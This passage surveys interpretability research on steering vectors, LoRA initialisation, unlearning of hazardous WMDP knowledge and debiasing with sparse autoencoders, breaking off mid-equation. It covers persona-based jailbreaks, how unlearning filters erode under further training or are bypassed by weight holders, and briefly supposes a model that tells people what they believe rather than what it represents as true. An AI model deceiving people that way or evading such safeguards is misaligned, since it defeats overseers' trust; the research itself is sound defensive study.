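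In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had language models play several hundred characters, recorded the average activation for each, and applied PCA to the averages. The first principal component separated characters similar to the models' usual helpful assistant from more fanciful ones. The researchers then defined the axis as the difference between the assistant's average activation and the average over the characters, which gave a similar direction.

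To keep a model in its usual role, they set a lower limit on how far its activations can move away from the assistant. If v is the axis, with length one, and τ is the limit, then whenever h·v falls below τ the activation becomes

h' = h + (τ − h·v)v.

With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the score of 2 is below τ, so the new activation is (2.6, 1.8), which scores 3. Activations that already score above τ don't change. This avoids some of the damage that adding a fixed multiple of v to every activation would do to ordinary responses.

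The limit roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a persona to get around safety training, with little effect on capability tests. The axis comes from labels for roles, not for harmful replies, but the researchers used measurements of harmful replies and capabilities to choose the layers and the limit. They mainly compared the models with and without the limit, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better.

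### Steering with ten example responses

Fixed steering vectors push every token equally hard, even when some need no push. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + (c·h + b)v.

The direction v comes from a supervised probe. Gradient descent then trains the vector c and the constant b at each layer to make example responses more probable. The 11 tasks, each with ten example responses, included solving maths problems step by step and writing code in C++ without being told to. The table shows average accuracy on ten of the tasks and excludes overcoming refusals, at which both fine-tuning methods failed.

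| Method | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with variable strength | 58.3% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Direction with fixed strength | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| LoRA | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |

Steering with variable strength beat fine-tuning on the three larger models and lost on the smallest. But it also had more supervision, because the probe's direction came from up to 200 prompts labelled for whether they contained the concept, and neither fine-tuning method used these labels. The result is still useful in practice, since these labels take much less work to produce than written responses.

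The researchers also replaced the probe's direction with a random one. Over all 11 tasks, a random direction with variable strength reached 72.4% on Qwen, compared with 65.1% for the supervised direction with fixed strength. The random direction required no labels, but it outperformed the supervised one only because its strength was trained on the example responses. On the three Llama models, it did worse than the supervised direction with fixed strength. On all four models, the supervised direction with variable strength was clearly better than both.

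The same experiments show that a direction can steer well without being a good detector. Averaged over layers, LoRA's directions detected the concepts with 70% to 74% accuracy, only slightly better than random directions, which reached 66% to 68%. The probes' directions reached 93% to 97%.

### PCA as a starting point for LoRA

Unlabelled structure can also improve fine-tuning. In the product BA that LoRA trains, A determines which parts of the activation the adapter can use. B usually starts at zero and A at random. The gradient for A is proportional to B, so A doesn't change in the first step and changes slowly after that. With little training, the adapter therefore depends heavily on A's initial value.

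Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, set A to the first eight principal components of the activations on the training examples. Their main tests used BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 numbers. Eight random directions capture on average 8/768, or about 1%, of the variation between class averages. The principal components captured up to 84%, although PCA uses no class labels.

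A further version, called PivotLoRA, also replaces A after three passes through the data with a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length one, and adjusts B so that BA stays the same. The table gives average scores over six classification tasks and includes a version that uses labels to choose the starting directions.

| Labelled examples | Random start | PCA start | Start chosen with labels | PivotLoRA |
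|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.402 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.451 |
| 64 | 0.488 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.575 |
| 256 | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.634 | 0.641 |

Choosing the starting directions with labels was barely better than using PCA, although the two versions also used different learning rates. With 64 examples, PivotLoRA had a higher average score than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. The gain over ordinary LoRA came mostly from the directions. With the same learning rates for B, a random start scored 0.444 on news classification and the PCA start scored 0.751.

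The advantage shrinks as labels become more plentiful. With the full training sets, PivotLoRA gained only 0.4 points over ordinary LoRA and did better on three of the six tasks. The pattern was similar for two Llama models on film reviews and news articles, where PivotLoRA did better in all four comparisons with 64 examples but worse in three of the four with 256. These results support using PCA alongside labels when labels are scarce, but they don't show that PCA can replace labels, because every version goes on to train on the labelled examples.

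### Locating the cause of an answer without curated pairs

Researchers can test whether part of an activation causes an answer by copying it from one prompt to another. Suppose the correct option is second in multiple-choice question X and fourth in question Y. If a small set of directions encodes the correct option's position, copying the activation's values along those directions from Y to X should make the model choose the fourth option in X.

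The standard supervised method learns these directions from a curated list of question pairs, each with the answer the model should give after the swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, pair questions at random instead. They specify only the possible answers and the rule for swapping them, and read the expected answer from the model's probabilities. On Gemma 2 2B, their method produced the expected answer after 90.8% of swaps, compared with 91.4% for full supervision, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

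The method without curated pairs needed more data to get that close, using 383 questions while the curated list was limited to 108. With random pairs drawn only from those 108, accuracy fell to 84.2%. The researchers had also used correct answers to remove questions that the model got wrong. In a separate test, omitting this filter lowered accuracy only from 90.2% to 89.3%.

On school science questions, training on the model's own answers had a clearer advantage. When the model had answered the second question wrongly, swaps using directions trained on its own answers transferred its answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on correct answers. Correct labels describe the question rather than what the model has computed, which is what the swap is supposed to transfer. With directions trained on correct answers, the swap produced the correct answer slightly more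 often, at 71.5% against 70.0%.

Muratore and Mathis also tried to make the model give a chosen answer without copying from another question. They trained a controller that turns the requested answer into an edit along a fixed set of directions. The edit worked in 83.9% of cases with principal components, 81.7% with supervised directions and 34.2% with random ones. The advantage of principal components over supervised directions was small, and was measured in one layer of one model. Training the directions together with the controller raised the success rate to 94.8%. As in the experiments with variable strength, taking the output into account made more difference than whether the directions were found using labels.

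### When a fixed shift is enough

Even the best direction can fail if the desired change has to differ from prompt to prompt. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, using models that generate images and videos. Other developers had improved these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, such as images that show the requested words correctly. Meral and colleagues instead added steering vectors to the activations of each model from before this training, using the same vectors for every prompt and every position in the image. On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning.

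The researchers fitted these vectors to the improved model's predictions, so the vectors aren't label-free. They also tried the average difference between the two models' activations, which requires no fitting. For showing words correctly, the average difference recovered 21.5% of the gain, while the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. The fitted vectors kept 96% of their effect after the researchers removed the part that lay along the average difference. The average change that training makes to activations can therefore be a poor guide to the change that improves the output.

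A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts because later layers combine it with the prompt's content. In one image model, the vectors worked mainly by changing what the image part of the network reads from the text part. Blocking that route left only 20.5% of the gain in showing words. The improved model also relied on this route, keeping 26.4% of its gain when it was blocked.

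Fixed vectors did less well at reproducing supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a new subject. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in resemblance, and LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. For reinforcement learning, LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on most of the models. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already do. A fixed shift may be enough for that, but drawing a new face requires information the model doesn't have.

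By this reasoning, steering vectors should work for the concepts in *AxBench*, since the models can already write about them when prompted. The low scores of PCA and latents on *AxBench* probably come from badly chosen directions and strengths more than from a limit on what fixed vectors can do. However, the image experiments had more flexibility because they added vectors at every layer, whereas Wu and colleagues steered one layer at a time.

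## Unlearning with and without the forget set

Steering mostly brings out something a model can already do, whereas unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology or the details of one person's life, while keeping everything else. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the texts to be forgotten. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers edit the existing one.

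The definition implies two aims, removal and preservation. The forget set contains the texts whose content developers want to remove, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should behave as before. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since developers could remove the content by making the model output only gibberish, or preserve the model's behavior by leaving it unedited.

### What counts as forgetting

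Many of the studies below test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for such knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%. To test whether the model keeps its other knowledge, researchers use MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as history and geography. Some studies count only the questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which excludes lucky guesses. The original model then scores 100% by construction, while guessing still scores 25%.

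In TOFU, another benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. They can also train a second model without the data on those authors and check whether the edited model behaves like it.

A good score on these tests may reflect removal, where the knowledge is gone, or suppression, where the model still has it but doesn't express it. Ren and colleagues point out that suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving hazardous answers, whereas a legal request to delete personal data may require removal. One way to tell the two apart is to train the edited model further on related text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. If the model then starts giving those answers again, the knowledge was only suppressed.

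### RMU, the supervised baseline

The usual supervised baseline is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and others published together with WMDP in 2024. It fine-tunes the weights of a few layers. Its loss, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, set out alongside their own, has one term for each aim:

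‖h_f − c·u‖² + α‖h_r − h_r⁰‖².

h_f is the edited model's activation on a forget text, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push h_f along u. In the second term, h_r and h_r⁰ are the edited and original models' activations on the same retain text. The weight α sets how much preservation counts.

Suppose h_f = (2, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target is (6, 8), and the first term is 4² + 7² = 65. If an activation on a retain text has drifted from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), its squared change is 0.02, which adds 2 to the loss when α = 100. Training therefore moves activations on forget texts far from their original values, to values that later layers can't use, and barely changes those on retain texts.

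RMU changes the weights permanently, but Ren and colleagues class it as suppression because it redirects activations and isn't designed to erase what the model learned. They class edits based on sparse autoencoders the same way.

### Clamping latents

The sparse autoencoder alternative leaves the weights alone and edits activations while the model runs. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the forget and retain sets and record how often each latent is active on each.
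2. Discard latents that are active on more than, say, 1% of the tokens in the retain set.
3. Rank the others by how often they are active on the forget set, and keep the top 10 or 20.
4. Whenever one of these latents is active, clamp it, which means setting its strength to a fixed negative number.

The autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, but selecting latents from it requires the same forget set that RMU uses. As with classifiers built on latents, outperforming RMU would therefore show that structure learned without labels is helpful, but not that labels are unnecessary.

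*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on two small Gemma chat models. The first test changed the value of one latent that responded to text about natural selection and mutation. Before the change, the model correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably have spread its probability over the options, so this looks more like a new false belief than ignorance.

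In the earlier example, where h = (2, 1) and the latent has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), setting the latent to zero gives (0.8, −0.6). Clamping it to −20 gives (−11.2, −16.6), far from any normal activation. Clamping may therefore work partly as RMU does, by pushing activations somewhere the model can't use. Farrell and colleagues tested this by intervening when the chosen latents were active but pushing along the directions of random latents. On Gemma 2 2B this removed much less knowledge, so the directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B it removed just as much, which suggests that the latents there served mainly to detect biology.

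In the main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, clamping and RMU reached similar scores on WMDP's biology questions. Clamping did more damage on MMLU but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues ran RMU at 27 settings and concluded that either autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve considerably before latents could compete with RMU.

### Clamping only when a trigger fires

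The obvious weakness is that a biology latent is sometimes active on harmless text. Two papers from 2025 therefore made clamping conditional.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, first raised the activation threshold for clamping. In a second version, they edit a different latent, whose description concerns refusals, whenever any biology latent is sufficiently active. The table shows accuracy for the base Gemma 2 2B model.

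| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping above a higher threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping a refusal latent | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both versions removed more of the target knowledge than RMU but preserved less of the rest. Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two measures by multiplying the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that the model kept by the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy that it lost. RMU scored 0.81, the higher threshold 0.80 and the refusal latent 0.82. These differences are small, and the scores are the best from a search over settings. The methods also used different retain sets. RMU used general Wikipedia text, while the latents were selected using texts on safe biology, which Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge may slightly inflate their own score. The success of the refusal latent is odd,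 because setting it to a negative value should make refusals less likely. The edit may just disrupt the model whenever biology comes up.

A larger win comes from Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*. Their method, dynamic guardrails, scores each latent by its average squared strength on the forget set divided by the same average on the retain set. It keeps the latents in the top 5% or 10% by this ratio, and from those takes the 20 or 30 that are strongest on the forget set. The trigger then looks at the whole input. It computes

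ρ = (tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active) / (all tokens),

and fires if ρ is higher than it is for 95% of the retain set. If 14 of a question's 40 tokens activate a chosen latent, for example, ρ is 0.35. When the trigger fires, the method clamps all the chosen latents on every token. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The table shows results for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, on questions that the original model always answered correctly.

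| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Clamping without a trigger | 59.2% | 99.0% | 52.7% | 99.2% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 26.7% | 99.7% |

With dynamic guardrails, the model's accuracy on both subjects is close to chance, with almost no loss on MMLU. All three methods used the same forget and retain sets, and Muhamed and colleagues tried 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 48 for their own method. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. They used the test questions themselves to choose these settings, but they did so for every method.

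RMU may still have been at a disadvantage, because Muhamed and colleagues searched 280 combinations of settings but fixed the learning rate, which may have mattered most. Wang and colleagues ran RMU on the same model with a learning rate ten times as high. They tried only one combination of settings, and it lowered accuracy on all of WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 37.6% to 27.1%, more than four-fifths of the way to chance, while keeping 98.5% of the original MMLU accuracy. The two tests also used different questions and slightly different limits on the damage to MMLU.

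Muhamed and colleagues also tested two collections in which the forget and retain sets overlap heavily, one of news articles and one based on the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, their method reduced the score for knowledge of the forget set from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the retain set fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. RMU reduced the forget score only to 26.6, though it removed slightly more of the model's ability to repeat articles word for word. The researchers tuned RMU much less here, fixing its learning rate and choosing only when to stop.

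Dynamic guardrails kept WMDP biology accuracy below 40% with only a fifth of the forget and retain texts, and became noticeably worse only with less than that. RMU's results varied erratically with the amount of data.

The guardrails run only at inference, so the model's weights keep all the knowledge, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the guardrails. A developer who offers the model only through an online service needs the guardrails to keep working after further training. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by training the models on the WMDP questions themselves, which is harsher than training on related text. RMU quickly lost its effect. With the guardrails switched on only after training, accuracy rose gradually. With the guardrails active only during training, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes through the data and then began to rise. Using them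 both during and after training extended the protection through the seventh pass. The comparison shows that a filter left in place is harder to train away than a one-time change to the weights, but it doesn't show that the filter removes more knowledge from the model.

### Latents as a guide for weight edits

Wang and colleagues use latents to improve RMU instead of replacing it. They rank latents by activity on the forget and retain sets, then take the directions of the latents most and least related to the target. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, and they require this vector to be a combination of the least related directions. They also penalize weight changes that fall outside the most related directions.

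| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| RMU guided by latents | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| One latent, pushed to −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |

The guided version scored 23.9% on the forget test, and RMU scored 27.1%. Guessing gives 25%, and a lower score is no better than that, so by this measure the guided version fully succeeded and RMU fell about two points short. The guided version also preserved more maths ability. Both methods ran at the same strength and preservation weight, with no search over settings, so RMU might have done as well with other settings.

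This method edits the weights and uses the forget set throughout. Wang and colleagues tested its robustness with reworded questions, but not with further training. On four reworded versions of the test, the guided method stayed at or below 25%, while the one-latent edit rose to between 33% and 42%. The one-latent edit also destroyed the model's maths ability. It is a poor representative of clamping, because the conditional versions did little damage to MMLU scores.

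### A trained trigger

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replace the simple trigger with a supervised classifier. They train autoencoders on general text without labels, then record how often each latent is active over a response, its maximum activation, and its maximum activation in the first 64 tokens. They fit a logistic regression to these measures to distinguish responses to forget questions from responses to retain questions. When the classifier detects a response to a forget question, the model answers "I don't know".

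On a small DeepSeek model, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 32.8% to 0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.5%. On Gemma 3 1B, WMDP accuracy fell from 32.2% to 0% and MMLU accuracy from 35.9% to 34.5%. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 28.2% and 25.7%, with larger losses on MMLU. But a model without the knowledge would guess right about a quarter of the time, so the 0% scores measure how reliably the classifier recognises the questions, not how much the model has forgotten.

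TOFU makes this clearer because it compares unlearned models with a model that never saw the forgotten authors. It measures similarity with the p-value of a statistical test, where 100% means no detectable difference. The method of Li and colleagues scored 0.01%, compared with 3.05% for RMU and 3.66% for the best baseline. All of these scores are poor, and a model that refuses to answer behaves especially unlike one that never learned the answer.

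The refusals survived further training and reworded questions almost perfectly, with accuracy at or below 0.25%. As with dynamic guardrails, the weights are unchanged and the filter stays in place. The baselines all edit weights, so we also can't tell from this experiment whether the autoencoder helped. A linear probe on raw activations might have triggered the refusals equally well.

The classifier partly learned a style of writing instead of cybersecurity, a familiar problem with training on labels. Li and colleagues traced some of its false alarms to individual latents and found one that responded to phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set's answers.

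### When the target is one person

Hazardous biology is a broad topic with its own vocabulary. A request to delete one person's data has a much narrower target, and ordinary dictionaries handle it badly. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace this to how autoencoders learn. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, the reconstruction error is

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …,

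where Eⱼ is the average squared length of part j and Cⱼ is the share of it that the dictionary captures. The autoencoder gains most by capturing the parts with large E. On TOFU, using one model, the three strongest directions in the background text had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest that remained in the forget texts after the researchers removed the background. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3% of the background reduces the error as much as capturing the entire target. This is the same problem of salience that defeats PCA when something else varies more than the target.

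To fix this, they use labels when training the dictionary. They write many paraphrases of the facts about each author and add a loss that trains the latents to respond similarly to texts about the same author and differently to retain texts and Wikipedia. In an ordinary autoencoder, the best latents were 1.9 times as active on the target author as on the background. The ratio was 24.5 for a dictionary that used the new loss and also separated shared latents from author-specific ones.

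Zehavi and colleagues then subtracted the chosen latents whenever they were active, on three models with one to two billion parameters. Ordinary autoencoders damaged the rest of the model's knowledge about as much as they removed the target knowledge. The contrastive ones were competitive with RMU but didn't clearly beat it. Each method got 25 tuning trials on each model, and its best setting was repeated five times. So for a narrow target, the label-free dictionary did worse than supervised fine-tuning, and only the supervised dictionary did about as well. The edit runs only at inference, and Zehavi and colleagues say it doesn't erase anything from the weights.

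A bigger dictionary might have room for latents specific to narrow targets. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders of five dictionary sizes on every layer of four models. For each TOFU author to be forgotten, they weakened the latents whose average activity was most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, the rise in the model's loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set.

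| Number of latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| About 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| About 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models a great deal but didn't help the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, the latents most specific to an author also overlapped less with those active on retained authors as the dictionary grew. No layer was consistently best. But selectivity is a ratio, so an edit that raises the two losses by 0.006 and 0.001 scores the same as one that raises them by 6 and 1. Hatua and colleagues compared autoencoders only with one another, at inference, so their results don't show whether a larger dictionary would match fine-tuning.

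### Removal that never sees the forget set

All the results so far depend on a forget set. Two experiments chose latents without one.

Muhamed and colleagues searched the written descriptions of latents for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant for each. They also had no retain set, so they couldn't compute the trigger's threshold and tried a range of fixed values instead. At the best values, the method beat both RMU and unconditional clamping, which had used the full forget set. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a label-free win in unlearning. However, the researchers used the benchmark scores to find the best thresholds, which were 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. A developer without test questions couldn't have known that biology needed three times the threshold of cybersecurity. The possible weakness in the RMU baseline also applies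 here.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, which chooses latents by the words they promote. It applies the logit lens to each latent's direction and keeps latents whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly relate to the concept, such as names from Harry Potter. A person then checks the list.

PISCES also edits the weights. In each layer, a component called the MLP, which earlier research links to the recall of facts, outputs a sum

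a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where the vectors v are weights and the numbers a depend on the input. Because the outputs are sums of these vectors, an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also take the vectors apart. PISCES finds the vectors in which a chosen latent is strong, sets that latent to a negative value, and writes the rebuilt vector back into the model. Nothing extra has to run at inference.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts from the chat versions of two models. ELM, one of the baselines, trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy on the removed concept after further training on related text that doesn't contain the answers.

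| Model | Method | Removed concept | Similar concepts | MMLU | Removed concept, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

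PISCES is best in every column, but its lead over the next-best method is well within the margin of error for removal on both models and for preservation on Llama. Its clear advantage over RMU is that less of the lost accuracy returns with further training. On Llama, further training restored 93% of the accuracy lost to RMU and 63% of that lost to PISCES. On Gemma, the figures were 74% and 43%. PISCES therefore seems to remove some knowledge that RMU only suppresses, although much of the knowledge PISCES hides is still in the model.

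Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the most careful tuning of any study here, trying 100 settings for each method on each concept and choosing among them with questions separate from the test. PISCES needs no forget set, but it still needs labels in the form of questions about the concept with known answers, which are used to choose the strength of the edit and how many weight vectors it changes. The supervised methods may also have had too little data, since the forget set for each concept was a single Wikipedia article.

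PISCES works only if the autoencoder has a latent for the concept. It did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, for which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found latents that promoted a clear set of related words. It did worse on uranium, for which they found no such latents. Models tended to lose more MMLU accuracy when the concept had more selected latents, probably because every rebuilt vector adds a small error.

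Neither experiment tested RMU with a synthetic forget set, which would be the fairest supervised comparison. A developer who can name a concept can usually have a language model write texts about it and use those as the forget set. If RMU did as well with synthetic texts, avoiding the forget set would have little benefit except where producing such texts is itself dangerous. There is also no evidence for narrow targets, since both experiments concerned broad topics or well-known subjects. A private individual is unlikely to have a latent with a matching description or a recognisable list of words, and Zehavi and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary dictionary may not separate that person from the background.

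## Removing a misleading cue without labels that isolate it

With a forget set, developers at least know which texts contain the knowledge they want to remove. A spurious cue is harder to remove if it always accompanies the target, because no labelled example contains one without the other. Suppose a developer wants a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that detects gender fits these labels just as well as one that detects occupation. In the earlier numerical example, a few labels still distinguished the cue from the target, because the two disagreed in 5% of the training data.

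*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons why developers might lack labels that separate a misleading cue from the target. The examples of each class may come from different sources, for instance if every scan of a sick patient came from one hospital and every scan of a healthy patient came from another. Human ratings of an AI's answers can cause the same problem. On easy questions, people may approve of all the correct answers and no others, so the ratings can't distinguish a model that gives correct answers from one that gives answers people approve of. The two models differ only on questions too hard for the raters.

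### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues propose a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), in which a person judges the latents that a classifier uses instead of labelling more examples. They tested it on biographies of male professors and female nurses with Pythia-70M, a very small language model:

1. Train a linear classifier on the confounded biographies, using the model's activations averaged over all tokens.
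2. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder latent, at any layer, affects the classifier's output. Keep the latents with large effects, of which there were 67.
3. Have a person judge whether each of these latents is relevant to occupation.
4. Ablate the irrelevant ones, of which there were 55.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same confounded biographies with those latents still at zero.

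In step 2, the researchers estimated each latent's effect from gradients averaged over ten points between its actual strength and zero. A gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with a latent's strength up to 1 and stays flat beyond that. At a strength of 3, the gradient is zero, although ablating the latent would lower the output by 1. Between 3 and 0, the slope is 0 for two-thirds of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is ⅓. Multiplying this by the strength of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

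In step 3, the person looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated each latent most and the words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it. The person removed one latent because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

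The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy counts "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50%. The last column gives the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
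| Trained on confounded data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Limited to similarity with 20 chosen words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

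Judging by the first row, the original classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. With retraining, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced labels, but its accuracy on its worst group was about three points lower.

Human judgement also chose latents at least as well as balanced labels did. The autoencoder was important too, because the researchers couldn't interpret the model's individual neurons, and ablating neurons worked much less well even when they used balanced labels to choose which ones.

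SHIFT used information that the supervised classifier lacked. The autoencoders trained on ordinary text, which mentions many women who aren't nurses and many professors who aren't men. Gender and occupation vary separately in that text, so the autoencoders could learn separate latents for them. The person then specified that only occupation mattered.

### Human judgement in place of missing data

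Marks considers this kind of problem the best use of interpretability. He attributes only about 35% of the field's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and thinks most of the value lies in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, a model might tell people what it predicts they believe instead of what it represents as true. Someone who could recognise the latents for the listener's beliefs could remove them without an example on which the two answers differ.

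Marks doubts that latents were needed to discover the gender cue in the biographies. He was impressed instead that researchers who already knew about the cue could remove it without any gender labels. The only other methods he knows of that can do this are concept bottlenecks, such as the classifier in the table that could use only a text's similarity to 20 words, including "hospital" and "tenure".

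His argument assumes that the autoencoder has separate latents for the cue and the target, and that people interpret them correctly. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, the description of the living-room latent turned out to be too broad.

### Deleting gendered words

A much simpler method does about as well as SHIFT on the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the confounded biographies and training an ordinary linear probe on what remained. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, both slightly higher than SHIFT's results.

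That probe used activations from an earlier layer than SHIFT's classifier did. At SHIFT's layer, word deletion reached only 86.5%. A developer with only confounded data would have had no direct way to measure which layer was better, so the higher figure may be partly due to choosing the layer with the balanced test labels. The task is also easy. A probe on another model reached 92.7% from the word embeddings alone, before the model had processed any context.

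SHIFT depends heavily on individual words. Ten of its 55 ablated latents came from the autoencoder for the embeddings, where an activation depends only on the current token. Ablating those ten alone, without retraining, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group.

Marks accepted the criticism in a comment on the post. He said SHIFT may work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. He sees very weak evidence that it would work more generally. SHIFT can still reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires a developer to know the cue beforehand.

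Deleting words doesn't use gender labels either, so the result supports Marks's claim that human knowledge can replace the missing data, but on this task people could apply that knowledge without interpretability.

### Creating the missing data

A commenter asked Marks whether developers would still lack the data if they put significant effort into creating it, since interpretability also takes significant effort. Developers could, for example, have a language model rewrite each biography with names and pronouns of the other gender. The labels would then distinguish gender from occupation, and ordinary supervised training would work.

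Such data are harder to create when people can't tell the cases apart, for instance when a wrong answer is convincing. Developers could still create simple examples that isolate the cue, and hope that what they learn transfers to realistic cases.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this approach on hiring. They took real CVs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

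These instructions worked with simple prompts, where interview rates were nearly equal across groups. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Some models explained their reasoning before deciding, but the explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

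To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed a difference in means for race and another for gender from synthetic decision scenarios. They divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one, giving a direction u. At every layer and token, they then moved the activation to the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u:

h' = h − (h·u − b)u.

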